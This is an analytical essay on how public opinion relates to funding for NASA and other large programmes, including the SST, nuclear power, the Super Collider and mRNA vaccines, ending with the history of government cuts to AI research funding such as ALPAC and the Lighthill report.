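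Steinberg first asked the students whether NASA got too much money, about the right amount or not enough. He then asked them to pick its share of the budget from six options between 0.1 and 25 per cent. The right answer was 0.5 per cent, and 52 per cent of them chose a figure at least ten times as high. Later he told them the true share and asked the first question again. The number who said "not enough" rose from 126 to 162, and the number who said "too much" fell from 84 to 61.

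The article calls this a 29 per cent increase in support, but the share of students who wanted more money for NASA rose from 29 per cent to 38 per cent. Even after hearing the real figure, 62 per cent still wanted its budget to stay the same or fall, compared with 71 per cent before. Steinberg also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the figure, so some students may have changed their answers because they guessed what he was hoping for. Ignorance of the budget therefore probably explains only a modest part of the public's reluctance to spend more.

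A 2006 Gallup survey suggests a larger effect. Interviewers told respondents that NASA's request was under 1 per cent of the federal budget, or about $58 per citizen, and 31 per cent of respondents then wanted an increase. In that year's GSS, which gave no such information, 15 per cent thought the country spent too little on space. But these were separate surveys with different questions, whereas Steinberg's students answered the same question both times.

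### Does NASA's budget follow the polls?

In 2011 Steinberg published a study in the journal *Space Policy* comparing General Social Survey results with NASA's budget from 1973 to 2008. He summarised it in *The Space Review* in an article titled "Having their Moon Pies and eating them, too".

Steinberg first turned each year's answers into a single number. The GSS codes "too little" as 1, "about right" as 2 and "too much" as 3, and the average for 1973 was 2.536. He shifted the scale so that "about right" became 0 and reversed it so that higher numbers meant more support, which gave −0.536. Every year's average was below zero, so he added 1 to make them positive, and the 1973 figure became 0.464. He called the result "tolerance" for spending because even in the best years more people wanted cuts than increases.

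The score equals 1 minus the gap between the share saying "too much" and the share saying "too little". In 1973 the gap was 53.6 percentage points, so the score was 1 − 0.536 = 0.464. A score of 1 means the two groups are the same size, as they roughly were in 2021.

Steinberg then used Pearson's correlation coefficient to calculate how closely tolerance and NASA's budget moved together. The coefficient runs from −1, when one series always falls in proportion as the other rises, to 1, when both always rise and fall in proportion. He measured the budget in two ways, and repeated the calculation with each budget matched to polls from two years earlier, because budgets are prepared in advance. For example, the White House sent its fiscal 2011 budget to Congress in February 2010, so it could have used polls from 2009 at the latest.

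| How Steinberg measured NASA's budget | Correlation with tolerance in the same year | Correlation with tolerance two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2007 dollars | 0.333 | 0.519 |
| Share of federal spending | −0.729 | −0.448 |

When the public was more tolerant of spending on space, NASA tended to have more money but a smaller share of federal spending. Steinberg concluded that Congress shrank NASA's share to please the general public, which leaned towards cuts, and gave the agency more dollars, when the public would accept it, to please space supporters.

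NASA's falling share of federal spending does not show that Congress wanted to shrink the agency. As The Planetary Society's *The Competition for Dollars* explains, total federal spending includes mandatory programmes. Two of these, pensions and health insurance, have grown enormously since 1973, so NASA's share would have fallen even if its budget had kept up with inflation. Cutting the share is also unlikely to have pleased voters, who estimated it at 20 per cent when it was below 1 per cent.

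Correlations can also be misleading when both series have a trend. If tolerance had risen by 0.01 every year from 1973 to 2008 and NASA's share had fallen by 0.02 percentage points every year, their correlation would be exactly −1, even if they were unrelated. Cinema ticket prices also rose over those years, and they would correlate strongly with NASA's shrinking share too. Tolerance rose over the period as a whole while the share fell, so a strong negative correlation was likely whatever Congress's reasons for its spending decisions.

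The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels and see whether the budget grew after tolerance jumped. Steinberg's account of individual periods gives little sign that it did. Tolerance rose from 1976 to 1980, but the budget did not start to grow until 1982. Two of the largest drops in funding came in 1988 and 1992, when the public was more tolerant than at other times. Between 1992 and 1996 tolerance rose while the budget fell. The two rose together only from 2000 to 2008.

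The correlation of 0.519 is the study's best evidence that Congress responds to public opinion, since it fits the budget timetable and is positive, as expected if Congress were responding. But even taken at face value, tolerance accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in NASA's budget. Steinberg had at most 36 yearly observations, and because opinion and budgets both change slowly, each year's figures largely repeat the previous year's. The tolerance score is also a national average that gives everyone equal weight, so it would be a poor way to detect whether Congress was responding to a small group of supporters.

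*NASA Funding in Congress* (2020) takes Steinberg's study as evidence that there is no clear relationship between public opinion and members' votes for space spending. This conclusion is more cautious than Steinberg's own and fits his data better. The paper adds that budgets in any policy area usually change in small steps from the previous year's figure.

### The public as a thermostat

Budgets might also influence opinion. This is the idea behind the thermostat model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995. In this model, people have some level of spending in mind, and what they tell a pollster is the difference between that level and what the government now spends:

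preference for more spending = preferred level − actual level

If the government cuts spending, fewer people will say it spends "too much" and more will say "too little", even if nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. Politicians who want to be re-elected then move spending to the level people want, and the demand for change dies down.

The model could explain why NASA's reputation recovered. By 1974 NASA's budget had fallen by about two-thirds after inflation, and in the following years the share of people who thought it was too high fell from about 60 per cent to about 40. The New Atlantis suggests that people may have noticed the cuts and decided that spending was now closer to what they wanted. If so, the cuts helped improve NASA's poll numbers, and the improvement did not mean that people wanted the money restored.

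The timing fits the model only loosely. Opposition to space spending rose quickly in 1966 and 1967, just as the cuts were starting. Sixty per cent of respondents still said "too much" in 1975, after NASA's budget had reached its lowest point. Between 2000 and 2008 the budget and the public's tolerance both rose, although under the model tolerance should have fallen.

The model may not apply to space. Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat*, expected people to react this way where policy is clearly defined and salient to them, and the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* lists defence, welfare and health as areas where researchers have found the pattern. Space is far less salient, and people who think NASA gets a fifth of the budget are unlikely to notice a 5 per cent cut. But they almost certainly noticed that the Moon landings had stopped, and a public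 that reacts to launches rather than budgets might take several years to conclude that NASA had become cheaper.

### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

Despite NASA's popularity, the White House proposed in May 2025 to cut the agency's budget by 24 per cent for fiscal 2026, which would have taken 47 per cent from its science budget. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Won't Win the New Space Race by Defunding NASA*, advocates warned that more than forty current and planned missions would end, and all seven living former heads of NASA science condemned the plan. The administration also wanted to return astronauts to the Moon, and that summer Congress passed a separate law giving NASA nearly $10 billion extra, mostly for human spaceflight.

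The Planetary Society organised a campaign against the cuts. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, reports that supporters sent nearly 85,000 messages to Congress and that more than 300 people lobbied in person. In January 2026 the House approved $24.44 billion for NASA, 1.7 per cent less than the year before, by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate followed by 82 to 15. Including that year's part of the extra money, NASA had about $27.5 billion, its largest budget since fiscal 1998 after adjusting for inflation.

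Kiraly, who runs the society's government relations, gives the campaign much of the credit. Its 85,000 messages amount to about one for every three thousand American adults, so this is plausibly a case of a small, committed group getting its way. But his account is a thank-you letter to supporters, and Congress treated other science agencies in much the same way. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Congress rejected deep cuts across the board, with small reductions for the National Science Foundation and slight increases for the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The public has far less affection for those agencies, which have no astronauts. The large majorities also reflect support for a package of three spending bills, of which NASA was only one part. Congress's habit of starting from last year's budget probably helped NASA at least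 as much as its supporters did.

Congress could not prevent all the damage. About 4,000 NASA employees left in 2025 under a government-wide offer of paid leave followed by resignation, and the offer did not require a vote on the agency's budget.

In April 2026, the month Artemis II flew, the White House again proposed deep cuts to NASA's budget (The Planetary Society, *The Space Advocate Newsletter, April 2026*, 2026). Officials had presumably settled most of the figures before launch, so the request is weak evidence of how they reacted to the flight. It does suggest that neither the previous year's defeat nor NASA's long-standing popularity had deterred them. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) gives the amounts Congress has considered since.

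| Stage | NASA total | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $24.4 billion | $7.25 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, White House request | $18.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee (May) | $24.4 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate subcommittee (November) | $24.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

Neither chamber had passed its version by early December. A stopgap law holds NASA's funding at the 2026 level until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Another extension into February or March looks likely, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

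On 23 November the White House asked Congress to add $2 billion for Artemis to that extension. According to *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026), it wants Americans on the Moon in 2028, before China gets there and before President Trump leaves office. NASA's supporters in the Senate also cite competition with China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes its bill as positioning the country "to win the race against China to the Moon". The White House is therefore seeking more money for Moon landings, which the public ranks near the bottom of NASA's tasks, while proposing to cut nearly half of a science budget that includes the public's favourite task, observing the Earth.

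## What happened to other large programmes that lacked public support?

Public hostility has helped to stop some large American programmes, but only when opponents could reach someone with the power to block them. Other programmes have failed because their costs grew and too few politicians had a reason to defend them. One lost its funding after a long-standing critic took charge of the department that paid for it.

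This section covers a supersonic airliner, nuclear power, a giant particle accelerator, the space station and mRNA vaccines. Only nuclear power and the vaccines fit the popular account of Apollo, in which the backlash followed the successes. The other three had not yet produced anything that worked when Congress voted on them.

| Programme | What had already succeeded | Signs of public opinion | Who decided | What else explains the outcome |
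|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, cancelled in 1971 | Designs only | Complaints about sonic booms, hostile mail to Congress | Congress | Rising cost, doubtful market |
| Nuclear power, no new orders after 1978 for decades | About 70 working reactors | Most people in favour until 1979, then a steep fall | Utilities, regulators, state and local governments | High costs, slower growth in demand |
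| Super Collider, cancelled in 1993 | Part of a tunnel | Little public interest | The House of Representatives | Cost more than doubled |
| Space station, saved in 1993 | Nothing in orbit | 58% in favour in 1992 | The House, by one vote | Jobs, foreign partners |
| mRNA vaccine projects, cancelled in 2025 | COVID-19 vaccines that most Americans took | A firm minority opposed from the start | The health secretary | Falling demand for COVID-19 vaccines |

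To stop a project, opponents usually need a veto point, a place in the decision process where they can block it, such as a planning board or a vote in Congress. Congress could have stopped the supersonic airliner nearly every year from 1963, but opponents did not win a vote there until 1970.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 the airline Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliners that Britain and France were developing. The next day President Kennedy committed the United States to building a faster airliner. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), the government was to pay 75 per cent of the development costs, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers the rest. Within two weeks four large aerospace companies said they did not think they could take part on those terms. The government's share later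 rose to 90 per cent.

Kennedy warned Congress that the supersonic airliner project might have to end if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if airlines would lose money on the plane, or if its sonic booms would disturb the public too much. A sonic boom is the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound. People hear it as an explosion along a strip tens of miles wide beneath the whole supersonic part of the route.

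In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which managed the supersonic transport project, tested how much sonic boom people would accept. Military jets flew over Oklahoma City for five months, producing about eight booms a day. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), an online copy of a case history from the 1970s, 73 per cent of the residents polled at the end thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength.

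The 73 per cent was a large majority, but the other 27 per cent of a city of 300,000 came to about 80,000 people. Residents filed more than 15,000 complaints and almost 5,000 claims for broken glass and plaster. Regular supersonic flights would have exposed every city beneath their routes to sonic booms indefinitely.

The real booms would also have been louder than the test booms. Boeing won the contract with a wing that swung back in flight, but abandoned the idea in 1968 because the machinery for moving it was too heavy. The replacement design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target. The test booms had averaged 1.3 pounds of extra pressure per square foot, while the new plane would produce about 2 when cruising and 3.5 when accelerating. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder or an explosion at close range. An unnamed official told the New York Times that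 the government was now "all-out for economics" and no longer cared about the boom.

### How a small campaign reached Congress

William Shurcliff, who worked at a physics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. He ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends. The league had only about 4,000 members, but Shurcliff sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, with maps of the places that would hear regular booms, and his handbook on sonic booms sold more than 100,000 copies.

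For three years this had little effect on the budget. Only nineteen senators voted against the airliner in 1967, and Warren Magnuson, a senator from Boeing's home state of Washington, boasted that he could have won over half of them if he had needed their votes. He and the state's other senator, Henry Jackson, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in funding for other people's projects.

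Expert advice did not stop the programme at first either. When Nixon took office, he commissioned two reviews. Officials from across the government carried out the first. They found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the sonic booms intolerable, and they doubted that the plane could compete with ordinary jets. Outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin carried out the second and recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway in September 1969, and his administration tried to keep both reports confidential. Representative Henry Reuss got the first one released, but Congress still approved the money by a wide margin.

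Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had privately advised against subsidising the plane, but he defended it in public once the president had decided, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." The argument inside the administration was over, and only Congress could still stop the project.

The votes changed in 1970. Protecting the environment had become a national cause, and campaigners raised the airliner as an issue in that year's congressional elections. In May Russell Train, the president's chief environmental adviser, testified that a fleet of 500 could greatly increase the water vapour in the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Supporters of the plane had dismissed this concern as a scare story, but testimony from an official of Train's rank made it respectable. Scientists later worried more about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust than about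 water vapour.

A new alliance, the Coalition Against the SST (for "supersonic transport"), attacked the economic case for the plane. It helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against it. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the contract money their states could expect, the coalition responded with its own map, showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. Apollo's critics never found as good a reply to the argument about jobs.

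That May the House approved the airliner's funding by 176 votes to 172. On 3 December the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove all $289.9 million, according to Voteview. Negotiators from the two chambers put the money back and the House accepted their deal, but the Senate blocked the deal on 29 December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Temporary funding laws kept the project funded for three more months.

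On 18 March 1971 the House voted against the supersonic project as well. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* gives the vote as 218 to 204, while the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives 217 to 204. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money (Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* lists it as 46 to 51, because supporters had proposed the motion). In May the House tried to use the cancellation fund to continue the work, but the Senate blocked it.

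New rules that recorded how each member voted on amendments made the House vote harder for the plane's supporters to win. Until that year, members could vote on amendments without having their names recorded, so they could help the airliner and still tell constituents they had doubts about it.

An aide to Magnuson thought public attention had made the senators' usual methods useless. Trading votes and pressuring colleagues worked on small issues, he said, but not with "the full focus of national attention" on a project. The airliner had been easy to keep while few voters were paying attention to it. This fits what happened to Apollo, where few voters noticed how their representatives voted on the budget, although in that case the lack of attention made NASA easy to cut.

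### Noise or money?

Historians disagree about why the supersonic airliner project failed. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that its opponents won mainly because of the sonic boom. *The Supersonic Transport* gives more weight to Congress's other priorities and to evidence that the plane would barely cover its costs.

Members of Congress mostly cited cost as their reason for opposing the plane. In letters written three years later, many who had switched to opposing it said they liked the idea but could not justify the cost. Burt Talcott of California said he had voted "solely" on budget grounds, and the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, mentioned the strain of the Vietnam War. Only a minority of the switchers said environmental concerns had changed their minds.

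These explanations may be too flattering, since a politician would rather look prudent than admit to giving way. There are also signs of public pressure. Senator Clinton Anderson, a close friend of Jackson's who had previously supported the plane, voted against it in the final vote. Time's *The Congress* reports that he said his mail had run heavily against it.

The two explanations also overlap, because the sonic boom damaged the plane's finances. To calm the opposition, the administration promised in 1969 that the airliner would not fly faster than sound over the United States. That ruled out many routes on which it might have made money. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate and a supporter of the plane, later said the economics had worsened once the government made concessions to environmentalists. Objections to the noise therefore gave members worried about the budget a stronger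 reason to vote no.

Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, said in the Congressional Record (1971) that the government would have spent $864 million by the end of March 1971, already more than Kennedy's limit, and that two prototypes would cost at least $1.342 billion in all. Representative Thomas Pelly, whose district was in Seattle, told the House in another part of the Congressional Record that finishing the prototypes would cost another $478 million and cancelling them $178 million, so for an extra $300 million the country would get two aircraft instead of nothing.

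Pelly was right to compare future costs and leave out the $864 million, which could not be recovered either way. But the two prototypes were worthwhile only if someone would pay to manufacture the plane. Boeing's plan for financing production was years overdue, and a senior official had suggested that the government might have to guarantee another $1 billion in loans.

Supporters also warned that 150,000 jobs would disappear. Proxmire explained that they had taken a forecast of 50,000 jobs for the late 1970s or early 1980s and tripled it to include people such as the engineers' barbers. About 13,000 people were working on the plane in 1971, compared with nearly 400,000 on NASA's programmes in 1966. Even so, Representative Dominick Daniels of New Jersey told the House that he was voting to complete the prototypes, whatever their merits, because about 14,000 people would otherwise lose their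 jobs.

Stopping the airliner did not require a majority of Americans to be angry about it. *The Supersonic Transport* credits "widespread public opposition", but its evidence is letters, press coverage, the work of campaigners and the poll in Oklahoma City. Voters did not have to replace the plane's supporters in the Senate either. Time reported that the eleven senators who arrived after the 1970 election split seven to four against it, as had the eleven they replaced.

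### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had achieved much more than the airliner. By early 1979, about 70 American reactors were generating electricity. In a 1977 CBS News and New York Times poll, 69 per cent approved of building more nuclear plants.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but public approval of nuclear power fell to 46 per cent in the following weeks. It fell again, to 34 per cent, in 1986 after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union.

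American utilities had stopped ordering reactors well before most of the public turned against nuclear power. They ordered about 40 in 1973 and only two in 1978, and by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they had cancelled dozens of earlier orders. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Journalists still cite nuclear power as the technology that protest slowed down. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*, for example, contrasts opposition to nuclear power with the futile resistance of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

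The main reason was that utilities no longer needed so many power stations. Electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and at less than half that rate afterwards. A reactor took about ten years to plan and build. Over that time, growth of 7 per cent a year would double demand, while growth of 3 per cent would raise it by only about a third. Utilities that had planned for the higher figure were therefore building more plants than they needed.

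Inflation and high interest rates made this worse. Most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity, so a utility has to borrow heavily and pay interest for years. Each delay raises the cost, even if the builders use no more concrete or steel.

This gave opponents some influence over the price. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators demanded changes to reactors under construction and plans for evacuating the people nearby. In 1983, Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, decided that the area around the new Shoreham reactor could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to help with the planning. The county controlled neither the plant's budget nor its licence, but the evacuation requirement gave it a way to block the plant. The utility finished Shoreham at a cost of more than $5 billion but never sold electricity from it commercially, and in 1989 agreed to hand it over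 to the state for one dollar.

Opponents of nuclear power sometimes won even when most voters disagreed with them. In 1976 California's legislature banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Californians rejected a stricter measure by about two to one that year, but the legislature's ban stood.

Elsewhere, companies kept finishing plants they had already spent heavily on. The number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990, while support for building more collapsed. Hostile opinion and the new rules probably made it much harder for the industry to recover, but they can't explain why utilities had cancelled orders before the accident.

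### The Super Collider and the space station

On 23 June 1993 the House came within one vote of ending the space station. The next day it voted by 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Department of Energy was building in Texas. The same members voted on both projects, and they were worried about the budget deficit both times. Both projects had become far more expensive than promised, and neither had yet produced any science.

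The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a ring 87 kilometres around, in which physicists would smash protons together at higher energies than in any other machine. Its estimated cost was about $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved it in 1987, and well over twice that by 1993. The Senate voted that September to keep funding it, but in October the House rejected a compromise bill that included the money by almost two to one, and the Senate agreed to end the project. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug just over a quarter of the tunnel.

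The collider's cancellation is easier to explain by a lack of defenders than by public hostility. Most voters had little reason to think about the project, and nobody organised a campaign like Shurcliff's against it. Twenty-five states had competed to host it, but most lost interest in paying for it once the department chose Texas in 1988. Japan never provided the large contribution that the project's managers had hoped for. Some physicists in other fields opposed it because they feared for their own funding, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the argument from national prestige.

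When Reagan proposed the space station in 1984, NASA expected it to cost about $8 billion. Launius quotes a NASA official who "reached the scream level at about $9 billion", meaning the most that politicians seemed willing to accept. NASA kept redesigning the station to save money, and by 1993 it had spent roughly $10 billion without putting any part of the station into orbit.

Polls on the space station were favourable, but support was declining. The National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014) reports four surveys that asked whether the country should build a station "large enough to house scientific and manufacturing experiments".

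| Year | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 72% | 23% |
| 1992 | 58% | 37% |
| 1997 | 63% | 31% |
| 1999 | 64% | 30% |

In 1992, 58 per cent of Americans surveyed supported the space station, but the question did not mention a price, so the result does not show that the same share wanted to pay for it. Launius finds that support also held up between 1995 and 1997, but those polls were conducted for Boeing, the station's main contractor.

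Supporters led opponents by 21 points in the latest survey, but half the House still voted to end the station. If one more member had changed sides, the station would now be a famous example of a popular programme that Congress cancelled. A vote that close could have gone either way for trivial reasons, so it needs less explaining than the 130-vote margin against the collider the next day.

The station had some protection that the collider lacked. The NASA centres and contractors working on it were spread across many states, and Europe, Japan and Canada had already agreed to build parts of it. Later in 1993 the Clinton administration brought in Russia, which gave the station the new purpose of keeping Russian rocket engineers in peaceful work and tying the two countries together. In June 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station.

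The surveys contain no evidence that a surge of enthusiasm produced those extra votes, since support was only five points higher in 1997 than in 1992. As with Apollo, foreign policy gave politicians a reason to pay for a space project, though this time the aim was cooperation with Moscow rather than rivalry.

### mRNA vaccines

The backlash against mRNA vaccines followed their rapid and successful development against COVID-19. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. In May 2020 the first Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines and manufacture them before trials had finished, and bought doses for the government. By December regulators had authorised mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, which had each prevented about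 95 per cent of symptomatic cases in trials.

(Pfizer took a large advance order but no government money for development, so Warp Speed deserves less credit for its vaccine than for Moderna's.)

About 80 per cent of Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 2023, usually one of these two. Throughout 2021 the health research group KFF found that only around one adult in seven said they would "definitely not" get vaccinated. Far fewer people wanted further doses, and under a quarter of adults took the updated vaccine in the winter of 2024–25.

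Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a nephew of President Kennedy, was one of the best-known opponents of the COVID-19 vaccines from the beginning. In May 2021 he petitioned regulators to withdraw their authorisation. He ran for president in 2024, dropped out and endorsed Trump, who then nominated him as health secretary. The Senate confirmed him in February 2025 by 52 votes to 48.

On 5 August 2025 Kennedy's department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He said the vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. They protect poorly against mild infection after a few months, but they have been much better at preventing severe illness, which is the main reason to take them.

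Kennedy's own views explain the cancellations better than falling demand for COVID-19 vaccines or a wish to save money. Many of the cancelled projects concerned other diseases, including pandemic flu. Three months earlier, the department had also announced a programme of about the same size to develop vaccines from whole, inactivated viruses, an older method.

No legislature had to approve it. When opponents of mRNA vaccines did need legislators' votes, they struggled. In February 2025 Montana's House, with a large Republican majority, rejected a bill to ban the vaccines by nearly two to one. Controlling a department let the opponents avoid such a vote. Voters had elected Trump for many reasons, and few of them can have been voting on the future of mRNA vaccines.

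The effects had spread to private investment by 2026. In January Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to pay for new late-stage vaccine trials, because opposition from American officials had made it too hard to earn the money back. The following month the Food and Drug Administration, whose approval Moderna needs to sell its vaccines in the United States, refused to review the company's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed that decision about a week later.

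### Unpopular programmes that went ahead

All five cases are well known, so they are a poor guide to how often unpopular programmes fail. Dramatic cancellations attract historians, and when a programme succeeds despite public objections, people tend to forget the objections.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a country starts 100 unpopular programmes and cancels ten. Fifty years later, people remember all ten cancellations, but they remember only five of the 90 surviving programmes as unpopular. Ten of the 15 programmes they remember as unpopular were cancelled, which suggests a cancellation rate of 67 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

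Apollo survived even though most Americans told pollsters that it was not worth the money, and NASA landed astronauts on the Moon six times. In 1969 the American supersonic airliner would also have looked like a survivor, because it had already come through a disastrous sonic boom test, two hostile reviews and several votes, but Congress later stopped funding it.

Concorde is a closer comparison, since British campaigners also opposed it because of its noise and cost. An editorial in New Zealand's Press (1971), written a few days after the American vote, predicted that the defeat would encourage opponents in Britain and France, and argued that neither government could safely ignore public opinion. Both governments finished the plane anyway, and it entered service in 1976. But opposition and poor economics limited the programme. The manufacturers built only 20 planes, and only the two countries'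 own airlines bought them.

France also kept building nuclear reactors despite protests. In 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on the site of a new reactor at Creys-Malville, and a protester died in clashes with the police. The French state owned the utility, planned the reactors centrally and gave local governments few ways to block them, and it went on to build more than fifty reactors. In the United States, opponents could appeal to counties, states and courts, and utilities had shareholders who could lose their money.

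There is also a bias in the other direction. Lists of unpopular programmes that survived and lists of famous cancellations both leave out programmes that planners never proposed because they expected a fight. After the FAA banned commercial supersonic flight over land in 1973, manufacturers had little reason to design an airliner for those routes, so there was no programme for Congress to cancel.

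## Who pays for AI, and has it lost its funding before?

Governments have cut their funding of AI research several times, usually because officials and expert advisers decided that it had not produced the promised results. Public opinion visibly played a part in only one of the three best-known cases, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, and that law took little money from AI. The companies that pay for most AI in 2026 are spending on a scale well beyond Apollo's.

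### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid researchers to make computers translate Russian scientific papers into English. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a machine that produced short, readable sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." But ten years later, larger systems were translating real scientific articles badly, and one rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets".

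In October 1963 the head of the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three agencies, to set up an advisory committee. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, known as ALPAC. The members decided to judge the research by whether it would soon save money, improve translations or meet a need, because those were the agencies' main reasons for paying for it.

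ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that machine translation was no better, faster or cheaper than human translation. People reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Georgetown's researchers had needed human editors to make their machine translations usable, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

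Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, but notes that several projects had stopped before it appeared. Georgetown's project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no money since 1963. Two other projects continued into the 1970s.

The committee wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Pierce recommended spending more money than before, for a different purpose: $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. ALPAC put past spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years, or $2 million a year, though Hutchins thinks the ten-year total was nearer $12 million or $13 million.

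There is no sign that public opinion influenced any of this. The translations were for scientists and government analysts, and most voters had no reason to think about them. Hutchins describes the reverse, with the report persuading the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research unless it had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, usually carries the name of Senator Mike Mansfield, who complained that the department had spent $400 million in a year on research unconnected with its mission. According to Physics Today, officials replied that this was the total for all fairly basic research, much of which had military uses.

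This mattered to AI because the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for most American AI research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) links the amendment to growing public concern during the Vietnam War about the "military-industrial complex" and the military's hold over university science. This is the only one of the three cases in which public opinion plausibly helped change the law. But the objectors wanted the military out of the universities, and few of them are likely to have had an opinion about AI.

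Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that the Army, Navy and Air Force then reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. These included a study of whistling swans and a 14-year effort to prevent tooth decay. The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of that year's money, about 2 per cent of the research budget. The eventual loss was larger, because many of them would have received more in later years.

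ARPA reviewed its own projects and disqualified none. It even kept a $9.6 million plan to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, although the GAO thought the plan belonged with the NSF. Within months, the House voted to drop the restriction, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*. Congress eventually softened the wording for the following year.

The amendment changed the kind of AI research ARPA supported more than the amount. The National Research Council found that funding for the three main university centres hardly fell, but that the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. Part of that change had other causes. ARPA's director told Congress that the agency had already reviewed all its projects for military usefulness in 1967 and 1968. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts, the new head of its computing office, also gave AI its own budget line, which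 made AI funding easier for others to question.

AI researchers could lose their funding without any action by Congress. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand continuous speech. One system, HARPY, came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to run the tests. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without funding the planned second stage.

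### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which distributed government money to universities, made the decision on AI funding. By the early 1970s its officials worried that AI was not producing the promised results, while researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. In 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, an eminent mathematician with no expertise in AI, about reviewing the field.

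Lighthill spent 39 working days on the review and charged £12.60 a day. He approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain. He dismissed the work in between, which he thought was mostly aimed at building intelligent robots, and he doubted that AI was a valid field of research. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly as a result".

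The council had presented Lighthill as an unbiased outsider. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) examined Lighthill's papers and found that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand. He also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. A reviewer with those views was likely to be hard on researchers whose robots were years from being useful.

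Academic quarrels played a part too. The leaders of the Edinburgh group had fallen out over administration and access to computers. When the council invited replies to the report, Donald Michie defended the group's work and asked for more money, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins largely sided with Lighthill. Michie's opponents did not need public support. The BBC broadcast a debate about the report in 1973, but Lighthill had submitted it the year before.

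The report also had consequences in the United States, where the Defense Department set up a panel to examine DARPA's AI programme. The panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA then moved money from robotics towards research with a definite military use. As with ALPAC, a small group of specialists had told a funder that it was getting poor value.

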